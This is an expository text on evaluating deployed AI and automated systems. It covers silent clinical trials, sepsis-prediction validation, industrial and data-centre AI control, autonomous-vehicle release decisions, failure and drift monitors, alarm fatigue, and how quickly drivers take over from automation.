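Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, ran a silent trial of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes the trial, which covered 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024. The software stored each prediction where clinicians could not see it, and the researchers compared the predictions with the actual stays month by month. This showed whether accuracy held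 up from one month to the next, which a single test on old records could not have done.

In the British National Health Service, a team tested software that looks for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays. The radiologists could not see its output. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the team used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare a safety case. A silent trial like this raises an ethical problem if the software detects a tumour that the radiologist missed and nobody looks at the output until months later. A hospital could make this less likely by having someone outside the patient's care team promptly check the most serious findings, although the trial would then no longer be completely silent.

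Hospitals have no agreed way of running silent trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on clinical AI in use, cites a 2026 finding by Tikhomirov and colleagues that these trials vary widely in terminology and reporting and lack formal guidance. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, an international collaboration called Project CANAIRI is writing guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

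Even a perfect silent trial cannot show that patients benefit, because nobody acts on the predictions. Showing benefit takes a trial that compares patients whose carers use the system with patients whose carers do not. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, a systematic review, cites a recent cluster-randomised trial of machine learning applied to nurses' records as they wrote them. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly assign whole groups, such as wards, to use the system or carry on as usual. This design suits alarms, because a nurse who learns from an alert about one patient may treat the next patient differently too. The system reduced the risk that inpatients would deteriorate, and the reduction was statistically significant, which means that chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A significant reduction can still be small,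 but such a trial gives more direct evidence of safety than any measure of a model's accuracy.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which makes software for patient records, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of those stays.

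Epic's model had a discrimination of 0.63, meaning a 63% chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) but raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of all stays). Only about 1 in 8 of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, and in many of those, doctors had already given antibiotics in time. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

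Epic had reported much better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. These codes can be imprecise about whether and when sepsis began. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, discrimination in outside tests also varied by hospital, from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

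These results have limited relevance to the model's newer version, which Epic released in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. This version uses a different statistical method and a clinical definition of sepsis, and it learns from each hospital system's own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

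Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Discrimination ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Staff still had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

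The thresholds show why a good result at one hospital may not carry over to another. An alert threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, while at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta a threshold of 37 caught the same share. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. The model also did better where more cases began in the emergency department, possibly because sepsis that starts later in a hospital stay is harder to predict.

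The 60% figure overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the model caught. The model gives no reliable prediction in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of cases at Michigan. If they are included, the model caught about 42% of cases (60% of the remaining 70%). The study showed that the model's predictions improved, but it did not measure whether patients fared better.

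### A distillation column and a data centre

The sepsis model only advises, but in two industrial tests an AI system controlled equipment directly. The evidence for both comes from the companies that developed or used the systems.

Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, tested a reinforcement-learning controller with the chemicals company JSR at a plant in Japan (Yokogawa, 2022). The controller ran part of a distillation column, which separates substances by their boiling points. Operators had been adjusting the valves by hand because rain or snow could change the temperature too suddenly for conventional automatic control. The controller had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible.

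Earlier versions of the technology had controlled a simulated chemical plant and a rig of three water tanks with devices that disturbed the flow at random. For the JSR test, engineers built a simulator from the column's design data, and the controller learned in it by trial and error. They then used past operating data, including data from periods with problems, to check what the controller would have done. Finally, they ran it on live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. This step resembled silent mode, except that the operators could see the output.

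The plant kept its existing safety functions, including the interlocks that block unsafe operations, and staff had a plan in case the AI system malfunctioned. The controller ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa reports that all the product met the specification and that operators "basically" did not have to intervene.

By the rule of three, 840 hours without a serious failure would still be compatible with one failure every 280 hours, or about every 12 days. The test also took place entirely in winter. The companies did not report how often, if ever, an interlock acted or an operator stepped in, which would have made the results more informative. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March that the plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, had officially adopted the controller. It had run the column for nearly a year by then, including other seasons. If no serious failure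 occurred in that year, the bound improves to about one every four months. That rate could be acceptable for a column with interlocks and emergency shut-off equipment, but it would be far too high for a controller that was the only protection against an explosion.

Google first used AI under supervision to cool its data centres, then gave it direct control. From 2016, the system recommended settings for fans and other equipment, and managers decided whether to apply them. This cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The operators also found that applying the recommendations took too much effort, which a test in silent mode would not have revealed.

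*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that replaced manual approval. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use. It discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the best remaining action against safety limits set by the operators. The data centre's local controller then checks the action against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI system breaks a limit, control moves automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also switch smoothly from AI control to conventional rules at any time. The design resembles runtime assurance, with the conventional rules as the trusted backup.

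Efficiency was 12% above its earlier level when direct control began and about 30% above it after nine months. Gamble and Gao say they chose to keep the system within a narrow range of settings and accept smaller savings. They describe the operation as safe but give no count of broken limits or switches to the backup. Such a count would help an outsider judge whether the AI system itself behaved safely or the safeguards had to intervene repeatedly.

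### Removing the safety driver

Buildings cool slowly, so an operator may have minutes to react. A safety driver in a test car has seconds, and may not be watching the road, as in the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Removing the driver is still the biggest step in testing a car, because the driver is a safeguard.

California sets a minimum for that step. Under new rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test first with a driver and then without one before offering a commercial service. According to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, a car must complete 50,000 test miles to reach the next phase, and a heavy truck must complete 500,000. Miles driven in other states can count towards a truck's total if the operating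 domain was comparable.

Driving these distances gives engineers experience but proves little about the injury rate, so the company needs other evidence. Even if nobody were hurt in 50,000 miles, the rule of three means the true rate could still be as high as about one injury every 17,000 miles, nearly 80 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

Waymo has published the most detailed account of how it decides whether to approve its cars for use. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for approving a particular combination of vehicle, software and place. For one criterion, engineers predict the rate of collisions at each level of severity and compare it with a human benchmark. The prediction combines collisions that happened with simulations of how near misses could have ended. Other criteria cover the car's responses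 to other road users' mistakes, its behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity, and how often it stops where it should not.

The specialist responsible for each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude dense fog from the operating domain, introduce the software to a few cars at a time, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide the miles between cities. In early 2020, for example, Waymo provided 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, of which 5% to 10%, or 50 to 200 rides, had no human driver, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*.

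A mileage cap limits the damage if the prediction is wrong. Suppose a release injures people 7.7 times per million miles, ten times as often as human drivers do. With a cap of 100,000 miles, the company should expect about one injury before it reviews the results. Without a cap, a large fleet might drive 10 million miles before the review and cause about 77 injuries.

Waymo sets its targets before each review but does not publish them in the paper, and the board weighs the twelve results by judgement rather than by formula. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release in the past. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. That is probably true, but it means that outsiders cannot tell how close a release came to failing. Waymo also profits when it approves a release. The people who examine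 its methods did not develop them, but they too work for the company. In *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready.

Deciding when to withdraw a system from use also takes judgement. Waymo's field safety team watches for new hazards and can have all or part of the service suspended. The California DMV can revoke a permit if a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", but Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules do not define the term.

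### Why disengagement counts mislead

For years, California required companies to report disengagements, the occasions when a test car left autonomous mode. The number of disengagements depends partly on what a company tells its drivers and where it sends them, so a low count doesn't by itself show that the car is safe.

Two companies might test identical software for 100,000 miles on similar roads. One tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt and records 100 disengagements. The other tells them to wait until danger is obvious and records 10. The second company appears ten times as safe, although its tests are more dangerous. It could lower its count further by testing on empty roads. Companies that compete on the count therefore have a reason to let drivers intervene later. A driver who takes over to park also adds as much to the count as one who prevents a fatal crash.

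The DMV has now dropped the requirement. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports included routine and precautionary interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must instead report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. Companies had asked for this narrower measure, which no longer penalises caution. But a company could leave out a takeover that stopped a car from driving into floodwater if every component was working and it did not class the misjudgement as a malfunction. Simulating what would have happened without each takeover, as Waymo does, is more informative.

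### Updates and changes in how people work

A test in the place of use applies only to the version of the system tested and the people who used it at the time. Waymo therefore reviews each new release, introduces it gradually and checks whether it performs as predicted. In California, certain changes also require a modified permit, according to Covington.

Hospitals can compare versions of a model on the same patients. When the four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study switched to Epic's new model, they kept the old one running silently, without sending alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. This problem is common with updates, because an organisation that relies on a system cannot easily switch it off to get a clean test of its successor.

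Live alerts can also distort the test. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other signs, staff had ordered a laboratory culture and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, which might make a false alarm look correct. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch, so a large effect is unlikely. However, the old model's alerts may already have influenced the earlier rate.

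Staff may also respond differently once a trial is over. Nurses who investigate every alert while researchers are watching may start to dismiss alerts after a few months of mostly false alarms. A hospital that cuts its night shift may have nobody free to respond in time for the alerts to be useful. In either case, patients could become less safe even if the model stayed just as accurate, so the hospital would need to measure how quickly staff respond as well as how well the model predicts.

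## Experiments on monitors

Once a system is in service, its operator relies on monitors to reveal when earlier test results no longer apply. Monitors differ in what they watch:

| Type of monitor | Signal | How engineers set the threshold | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty monitor | Inputs unlike the training data | From scores on familiar inputs, or a statistical test on a batch | None for a single strange input; days to months for gradual drift |
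| Uncertainty monitor | Low confidence, or several different answers to the same input | From scores in successful runs | Available before the system acts, if the computer is fast enough |
| Rule check | Outputs that break a physical or logical rule | From the rule, with a margin for sensor error | Almost none |
| Outcome monitor | Errors, injuries or damage | From the rate that the organisation will tolerate | Seconds to months |

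At the flooded underpass, a novelty monitor might detect that the camera image resembles nothing in the training data. An uncertainty monitor might detect that the software's depth estimates vary widely. A rule check would detect a navigation error that moved the car's estimated position 50 metres in a tenth of a second. It would miss black water that the software confidently classifies as wet asphalt, because that output breaks no rule. An outcome monitor would record the water once it had entered the motor.

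### Conformal calibration

Novelty and uncertainty scores have no natural alarm threshold, so engineers have to choose one. Conformal calibration sets it using scores from successful runs. For example, engineers could record the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and use the highest of those as the threshold. If another successful run takes place under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new run exceeds the threshold and triggers a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. This limit applies to the whole run rather than to each check, and it holds for any distribution of scores. With n successful runs, the lowest false-alarm probability that the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit requires at least 99 runs.

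The guarantee does not limit missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Guaranteeing a detection rate would require examples of failures, which are dangerous to collect on a real machine. The guarantee also no longer holds if conditions change after calibration, which is often when a monitor is most needed.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor on five robot tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel. The monitor combines a novelty score with an uncertainty score. The novelty score relies on a small neural network that learns to imitate another on familiar images and does so less accurately on unfamiliar ones. For the uncertainty score, the monitor samples many possible movements and measures how widely they scatter. To provoke failures, the researchers changed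 things such as the size of the blocks.

| Alarm condition | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, guaranteed threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% of the way through |
| Both scores high, more sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score high, more sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The guarantee does not cover the more sensitive threshold. Even the threshold it does cover produced false alarms in 16% of successful runs, although the researchers had set limits averaging 5.5%. One likely reason is that they calibrated the monitor under normal conditions and tested it partly under altered ones. They also trained and calibrated it on the same runs, which they acknowledge the proof does not strictly allow. For the two real-robot tasks, they had only ten calibration runs, too few to guarantee a false-alarm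 rate below about 9%.

Engineers can calibrate a monitor on more varied conditions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added calibration runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. On a real robot, this raised one monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.41 to 0.54. However, an alarm that was always on would have scored 0.73, because the robot failed in more than half of its attempts. The monitor's scores are averages over many thresholds, so it might do better with a well-chosen threshold.

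### Failure detectors for robots

Many recent monitors are for general-purpose robot controllers, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The monitor in *SAFE* (2025) is a small network trained on successful and failed runs to turn the controller's internal signals into a failure score, which takes less than a millisecond to compute. Sampling ten possible movements instead of one slows the same controllers by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.2, which can be too slow for a robot that has to react quickly.

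In simulation, the *SAFE* monitor scored 0.73 to 0.80 for discrimination (the measure used for the sepsis models) on tasks that were new to it, depending on the controller. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) retested it on the same ten tasks but trained it on three of them instead of seven, and it scored only 0.55 to 0.70 on the rest. A company whose robots constantly receive new instructions should expect results closer to the lower range, unless it can collect failures from many kinds of task.

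Ma and colleagues also tested a monitor close to a rule check, trained only on signs that a robot is probably failing, namely that it has frozen or that its successive plans contradict each other. The monitor's discrimination was at least 0.71 for the controller π0-FAST but at most 0.42, which is worse than guessing, for a related controller, π0. When π0-FAST fails, it tends to swing its arm about, whereas π0 often repeats the same unsuccessful grasp, so its plans look steady.

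Rankings of monitors also change with the controller. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without a false alarm. For the controller OpenVLA, the monitor by Römer's group was the most accurate, at 81%, but its first alarm came on average 81% of the way through a failed run, counting missed failures as 100%. The ReAP monitor, which also predicts the result of a movement before the robot makes it, was 77% accurate and raised its first alarm 33% of the way through on average. For the controller π0, a plain novelty monitor was the most accurate, at 87%.

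Römer and colleagues found that monitors that add up their scores over an entire run recognise failures mainly because failed runs last longer. Such a monitor can do well in tests even though its alarm may come too late, for example after the robot has dropped a pan.

Lead time is therefore as important as accuracy, but it is hard to measure because someone has to decide when a failure began. Ma and colleagues checked the recordings frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went wrong. At the best threshold, their monitor's average first alarm came before the average marked moment. *ActProbe* (2026), which uses only the planned movements, also reports alarms before a failure becomes visible. But many alarms can be late even when the average is early, and some early ones may be false alarms in runs that later failed for another reason.

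There are fewer results from real robots. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor caught 8 of 11 failures in a task at a stove and raised a false alarm in one of 8 successful attempts. The alarm came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. Operators usually stopped it about two seconds after the failure began, so the typical alarm probably came around the start of the failure. With so few attempts, the true detection rate could be from about 39% to 94%, and the false-alarm rate from under 1% to over 50%.

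In a second task, with cups, a monitor caught all six failures with the second cup but none of the four with the first. Attempts that failed on the first cup ended before the robot reached any state that the monitor had learned to recognise. An overall detection rate may not show that a monitor misses every failure of one kind.

### Would a monitor have noticed COVID-19?

In a hospital, an important change may develop over weeks. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment. They had 239,235 chest X-rays, taken from 2016 to 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a classifier that looked for 14 findings. They tracked the classifier's accuracy and tested three drift monitors that worked without the correct diagnoses. One compared recent X-rays with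 older ones, another compared the classifier's outputs for them, and the third combined both comparisons. For COVID-19, each check compared 500 recent images with 500 older ones. The monitor raised an alarm if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

The classifier's discrimination hardly changed during the first wave, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the new disease. The combined monitor detected the drift only after a delay, though the change was obvious to radiologists. From March 2020, X-rays with cloudy patches in both lungs rapidly became more common, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses.

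The steady accuracy did not prove the classifier was safe, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings. A classifier can still recognise familiar diseases well when patients arrive with one for which it has no category. Averages can also hide changes in individual findings. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the overall scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings changed more.

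Smaller changes take far more images to detect. With samples of 500, the combined monitor never detected an increase in the share of male patients, and with samples of 4,000 it did so only when the increase reached 40%. Collecting 4,000 chest X-rays takes a large hospital days but may take a small one months. The monitor was also more sensitive to an increase in patients aged 18 to 35, where 5% was enough to trigger an alarm, than in patients over 65, where it took 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference.

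Checking more often catches changes sooner but adds false alarms. At a 5% threshold, a hospital that ran an independent check every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Control charts, which factories have long used to track quality, are an alternative. Staff plot a daily measurement and investigate when it leaves its normal range. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* tested control charts with 100 images a day over 60 days. Among other changes, it detected a switch from adults' to children's X-rays, which is a much larger change than a slow shift in patients' ages.

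Hospitals could avoid some of these problems by measuring errors directly, but a correct diagnosis may arrive months after the classifier missed a tumour. A hospital can pay radiologists to check a sample of images sooner, but the result is reliable only if the sample still resembles the hospital's patients. Suppose a classifier is right for 95% of men and 75% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its mix of patients. The measured accuracy is 93%. If the mix reverses, the true accuracy falls to 77%, but the monthly check still gives 93%. A drift monitor that needs no diagnoses can detect such a change, so that the hospital knows to update the sample.

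### Unusual inputs and dangerous ones

Drift alarms are useful as warnings only if the drift affects safety, and often it does not. A taxi that encounters a carnival float for the first time may stop safely behind it. In experiments by Römer and colleagues, one monitor that checked only for unfamiliar inputs raised a false alarm in 76% of successful runs. Such a monitor can also miss hazards that look familiar, such as a wet road that hides deep water.

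Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, demonstrated the difference with two chest X-ray classifiers. In six tests, they altered the classifiers' internal signals in ways that could not affect the outputs. A monitor of the internal signals raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, for example by blurring or darkening them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%.

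The average change in the classifier's predicted probabilities best predicted how much one measure of error would worsen, but other signals did better for other measures. A hospital must therefore decide which errors matter before it chooses a monitor. Both classifiers were too weak on these images to pass the study's own quality test, so the percentages may not apply to a good product. The result of the six tests depends much less on the classifiers' quality, because the alterations left the outputs unchanged by design.

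Novelty detection also has a theoretical limit. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), which extends a 2022 paper, proves that in several settings no algorithm trained only on familiar data can reliably learn to recognise unfamiliar data. An intuitive reason is that the two kinds of data can overlap, as when deep water and wet asphalt produce identical sensor readings.

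Novelty monitors can still be useful. Fang and colleagues note that some of the conditions behind their proofs may not hold in practice. Telling a chest X-ray from a photograph of a knee is easy because the two hardly overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard, which lets the amount of data needed differ from case to case. But a company may not know in advance how much data its case needs, and it cannot collect examples of a hazard that nobody has thought of.

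### Alarm fatigue

People who receive mostly false alarms may start ignoring all alarms. The best measurements of this alarm fatigue come from hospitals, mostly from prescribing software that uses simple rules instead of machine learning.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, reports that clinicians in different healthcare systems overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about drugs that interact badly, with a median of 87%. It also describes a large medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew and redesigned the system, which cut the number of alerts by 75%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians can get into the habit of overriding drug allergy alerts and miss the ones that matter.

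A high override rate does not by itself show that patients are in danger. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a clinician may have good reason to override a duplicate message or a known exception. Of 48 alerts at the medical centre, about 44 were insignificant. If staff there had overridden 87%, or about 42, every override could have been correct, but overriding that many at random would have dismissed three or four of the four alerts that mattered. Hospitals therefore need to know which alerts staff override, how quickly staff respond to the others and what happens to the patients.

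Monitors worn on the body raise similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined the devices' alerts. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Nurses ignored some alarms, including ones that could have signalled a deteriorating patient, and in some studies staff deliberately switched alarms off. The studies show that extra alarms have drawbacks, but because they measured different things, the count does not show that wearable monitors harm patients overall.

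### Judging a monitor by the harm it prevents

Some researchers argue that a monitor should be judged by how much harm it prevents in the whole system, not by its detection scores. Epic's original sepsis model, for example, often flagged patients whom doctors had already treated. Such alerts count as detections but prevent no harm. *PREFAIL* (2026) partly applies this standard to robots by counting a correct warning as a false alarm if it comes too late for anyone to act on it. The break-even calculation by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues goes further by including the cost of the response.

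Preventing harm is the right goal, but harm is difficult to measure directly. Suppose accidents happen once in 10,000 operations and a monitor prevents half of them. A trial would need about 470,000 operations with the monitor and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The result would also depend on staffing and training, so it might not apply at another site. Detection scores are available much sooner and help engineers learn why a monitor fails.

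A practical compromise is to measure each step between the hazard and the harm. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of dangerous events, 70% of those alarms come in time, staff act on 50% of the timely ones, and their action works 80% of the time. The monitor then prevents about 25% of the accidents (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8). Raising detection to 99% would raise this to only 28%, while getting staff to act on 90% of timely alarms would raise it to 45%. To find the net benefit, the organisation must also subtract any harm that false alarms cause.

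## Experiments on handing control to a person

Many safeguards rely on a person who answers an alarm, takes the controls or orders a shutdown. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make that job harder, because designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to handle the rarest and most difficult moments with less practice than before.

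Her main examples came from industrial plants. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner when it fails. The expert may also know too little about the plant's current state. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

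Watching for failures is hard too. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An automatic alarm can detect failures, but then someone has to notice when the alarm itself fails. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Unless the system reports each function it loses, this advice conflicts with graceful degradation, which NIST plans to address in its profile for critical infrastructure.

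Her rule for emergencies depends on how fast a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. A person can take over if the process can safely wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

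### From the alert to stable control

A handback has five steps: the driver notices the need to take over, understands the situation, decides what to do, acts, and regains stable control of the car.

Drivers may fail to regain control if the automation stops working without an alert. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis by Alexander Eriksson, reports that more than a third of drivers in a 1997 experiment by Stanton and colleagues failed to do so after their adaptive cruise control failed. The review *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs* also lists such silent failures among the main influences on takeover time.

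People take longer to understand a situation when there is more to take in. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on handbacks. In one experiment it cites, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.6 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds.

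Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver first turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way, so it leaves out the fifth step, regaining stable control. Liang and colleagues also report that the time drivers need to get physically ready, for example by putting their hands on the wheel, varies little between situations. This suggests that most of the variation in takeover time comes from understanding and deciding.

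### Warnings of five and seven seconds

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, tested how much warning a distracted driver needs. In a driving simulator, 32 BMW employees travelled at 120 kilometres an hour in automated mode while doing a visual task on a screen. The researchers told the drivers that the system was flawless and would alert them if they had to take over. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed a crash in their lane, just as the car sounded a tone and displayed an icon. Half of the drivers had five seconds before reaching the crash, and the other half had seven. The next lane was free. A comparison group drove the same route manually, without a warning tone.

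Drivers given five seconds to take over first braked or steered after 2.1 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds did so after 2.9. The seven-second group therefore used 0.8 of its two extra seconds before acting and had 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. Three of the 15 drivers in the analysis stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder when given five seconds.

Drivers given seven seconds to take over from automation did not do as well as those who had been driving all along. Their strongest braking or swerving averaged 5.7 metres per second squared, compared with 1.8 for manual drivers with the same time available. In both automated groups, only a minority of drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so they could have hit a car in the blind spot. Later experiments nevertheless often used seven seconds.

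Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, followed drivers for longer after the handback. They analysed 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway at about 70 miles an hour. In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes of use, and in another, when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds. In both cases, drivers took about 10 seconds to resume control, made exaggerated steering corrections over the next 10 to 15 seconds, and steered steadily only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 1,250 metres in 40 seconds.

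Eriksson's thesis suggests that the delay may have been longer because the car gave no advance request to take over. A clear request might shorten the first 10 seconds, but drivers could still need time to steady their steering. A driver who takes over three seconds after an alert may therefore not yet have good control of the car.

### Unhurried takeovers in a simulator and on a motorway

Many handbacks will be routine, such as when a car approaches its motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied these in a simulator with 26 drivers. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked the driver to resume control or hand it back to the car. The researchers told drivers to comply only when they felt it was safe. The median takeover time was about 4.5 seconds when drivers had no other task and 6.1 seconds when they were reading a magazine.

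In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) repeated the test without the magazine on the M40 and M42 motorways in England. Twelve drivers used a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, and a safety driver sat beside them.

| Time to resume control | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |
| Median | 4.6 s | 3.1 s |
| Slowest | 25.8 s | 15.4 s |

The slowest takeover on the motorway covered 480 metres at 70 miles an hour, which shows that drivers may not take over promptly when a request is not urgent. This driver may have been waiting for a safe moment, as instructed, so the result does not show how long the same person would take in an emergency.

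Drivers took control about 1.5 seconds faster on the road than in the simulator, but real danger may not be the only reason. In the simulator, they had to press a button on a tablet in the centre console, whereas in the Tesla used on the road they could brake, steer or push a stalk. The road group had also taken extra driver training and had used driver assistance before.

Eriksson and colleagues found a strong correlation between the simulator and road times and concluded that simulators are a valid tool for comparing conditions. However, different people took part in the two tests, and the researchers sorted each set of times from fastest to slowest before comparing them. Two lists sorted this way are almost always correlated, so the result shows that the two sets of times had a similar spread, not that a driver who is slow in a simulator is also slow on the road.

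Times from manufacturers' road tests are often shorter still. Google reported in 2015 that its professional test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond across 272 failures on public roads. Liang and colleagues cite another set of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, in which four manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.8 to 3.1 seconds. Professional test drivers are paid to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter who is reading would respond.

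### Why the average is the wrong design figure

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Mean takeover times averaged 2.7 seconds and ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had no handheld device or visual task, and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

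A designer who built a car around the 2.7-second average would endanger many drivers. Takeover times are typically right-skewed, which means that most drivers respond fairly quickly while a few take far longer. In one experiment in Liang's review, young drivers who had been reading took 3.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.8 seconds. If their times follow a lognormal curve, a common right-skewed shape, the number of slow drivers depends on the time allowed as follows:

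| Time allowed for the first action | Drivers who have not yet acted, per 10,000 handbacks |
|---|---|
| 3.6 s (the average) | 4,100 |
| 5 s | 1,800 |
| 7 s | 500 |
| 10 s | 80 |
| 15 s | 5 |

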